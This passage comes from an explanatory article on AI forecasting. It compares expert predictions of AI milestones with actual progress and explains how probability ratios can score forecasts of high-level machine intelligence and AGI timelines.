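| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2021 | 2022 |
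| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not yet |

("Not yet" describes the position when Asterisk published the comparison.)

Researchers were too pessimistic about writing and programming, but too optimistic about laundry and some video games. All three tasks that AI managed earlier than forecast were achieved with language models, so someone who failed to foresee those models in 2016 would have got all three forecasts wrong.

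More recent forecasts have also been too low. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert had forecast a top score of 14%, but the best system scored 33%. The benchmark's problem sets change, so the two figures may not refer to the same problems, though the gap is in the same direction as the error in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress.

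### Why the main forecasts are hard to score

Milestones like these give a forecaster many results to learn from, while AGI arrives only once. One way to compare two forecasters is to ask how much probability each gave to what actually happened. The median respondent in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2022, and so a 90% chance that it wouldn't. It didn't. Someone who had said 1% gave that outcome a 99% chance, and does better by a factor of

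0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

If the two forecasters had seemed equally likely to be the better one, the odds would now favour the sceptic by only about 52% to 48%. It would take 24 independent results like this to favour the sceptic by ten to one. If HLMI had arrived by 2022, that single result would have favoured the other forecaster by ten to one.

The survey's 50% date of 2040 will be a slightly better test. Suppose another forecaster gives HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, that forecaster will have given the actual outcome 1.8 times the probability the median respondent did (90% against 50%). If it has arrived, the median respondent will have given the outcome five times the probability the other forecaster did (50% against 10%). The result would count heavily against anyone who was nearly certain and wrong. If HLMI hasn't arrived, someone who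 gave it a 99% chance will have given the actual outcome one-fiftieth of the probability the median respondent did.

Whether or not high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives by 2040, the result won't show whether 2040 was a good median, since events should come later than a good median half the time. Having 170 respondents doesn't help, because they all forecast the same event. The result also can't distinguish a narrow forecast from a wide one if both gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040. People may not even agree on whether a machine can do "most human professions", and if a war stops research first, the forecasts can't be scored, because the survey assumed research would continue.

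The AI Futures Project's forecasts will be easier to score. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it about 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Lifland will have given the correct outcome about five times the probability that Kokotajlo did.

### From near milestones to AGI

According to research that Armstrong and Sotala cite, experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters can get this practice on AI benchmarks, but not on AGI itself. Those who forecast benchmarks well should also do somewhat better on AGI, because faster computers, better algorithms and larger budgets affect both. A forecaster who keeps underestimating progress has probably misjudged the speed of research, which would make their dates for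 later milestones wrong too.

The three milestones in the table that came early took five or six years instead of the ten forecast in the 2016 survey. If the wait for HLMI shrank by the same proportion, the survey's date would move from 2061 to between about 2038 and 2043. AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave 2042, so researchers may already have made roughly this correction. But this calculation uses only the milestones that came early, and one based on laundry would move the date later than 2061.

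In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues that the people who worried about AI early have earned some trust. He isn't a neutral judge, because he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of them. They do deserve credit for taking rapid progress seriously when few others did, but that doesn't show they predicted dates correctly. Armstrong's breakdown shows that AGI researchers and futurists disagreed a good deal among themselves about dates.

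Success on one task may also reveal little about when machines will manage others. Some early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but this was little help in predicting when machines would hold a conversation. AGI needs the hardest kinds of intellectual work as well as the easiest, so the milestones that are running late may matter more than the ones that came early. If one of those kinds of work depends on an insight nobody has had, a good record of predicting benchmark scores won't help much in predicting when that insight will come.

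A forecaster's record is better evidence when the new question closely resembles the old ones. Someone who has predicted programming benchmarks well for several years deserves considerable trust about when AI will take over most programming. The same record is much weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do every kind of intellectual work, especially if that date is decades away.
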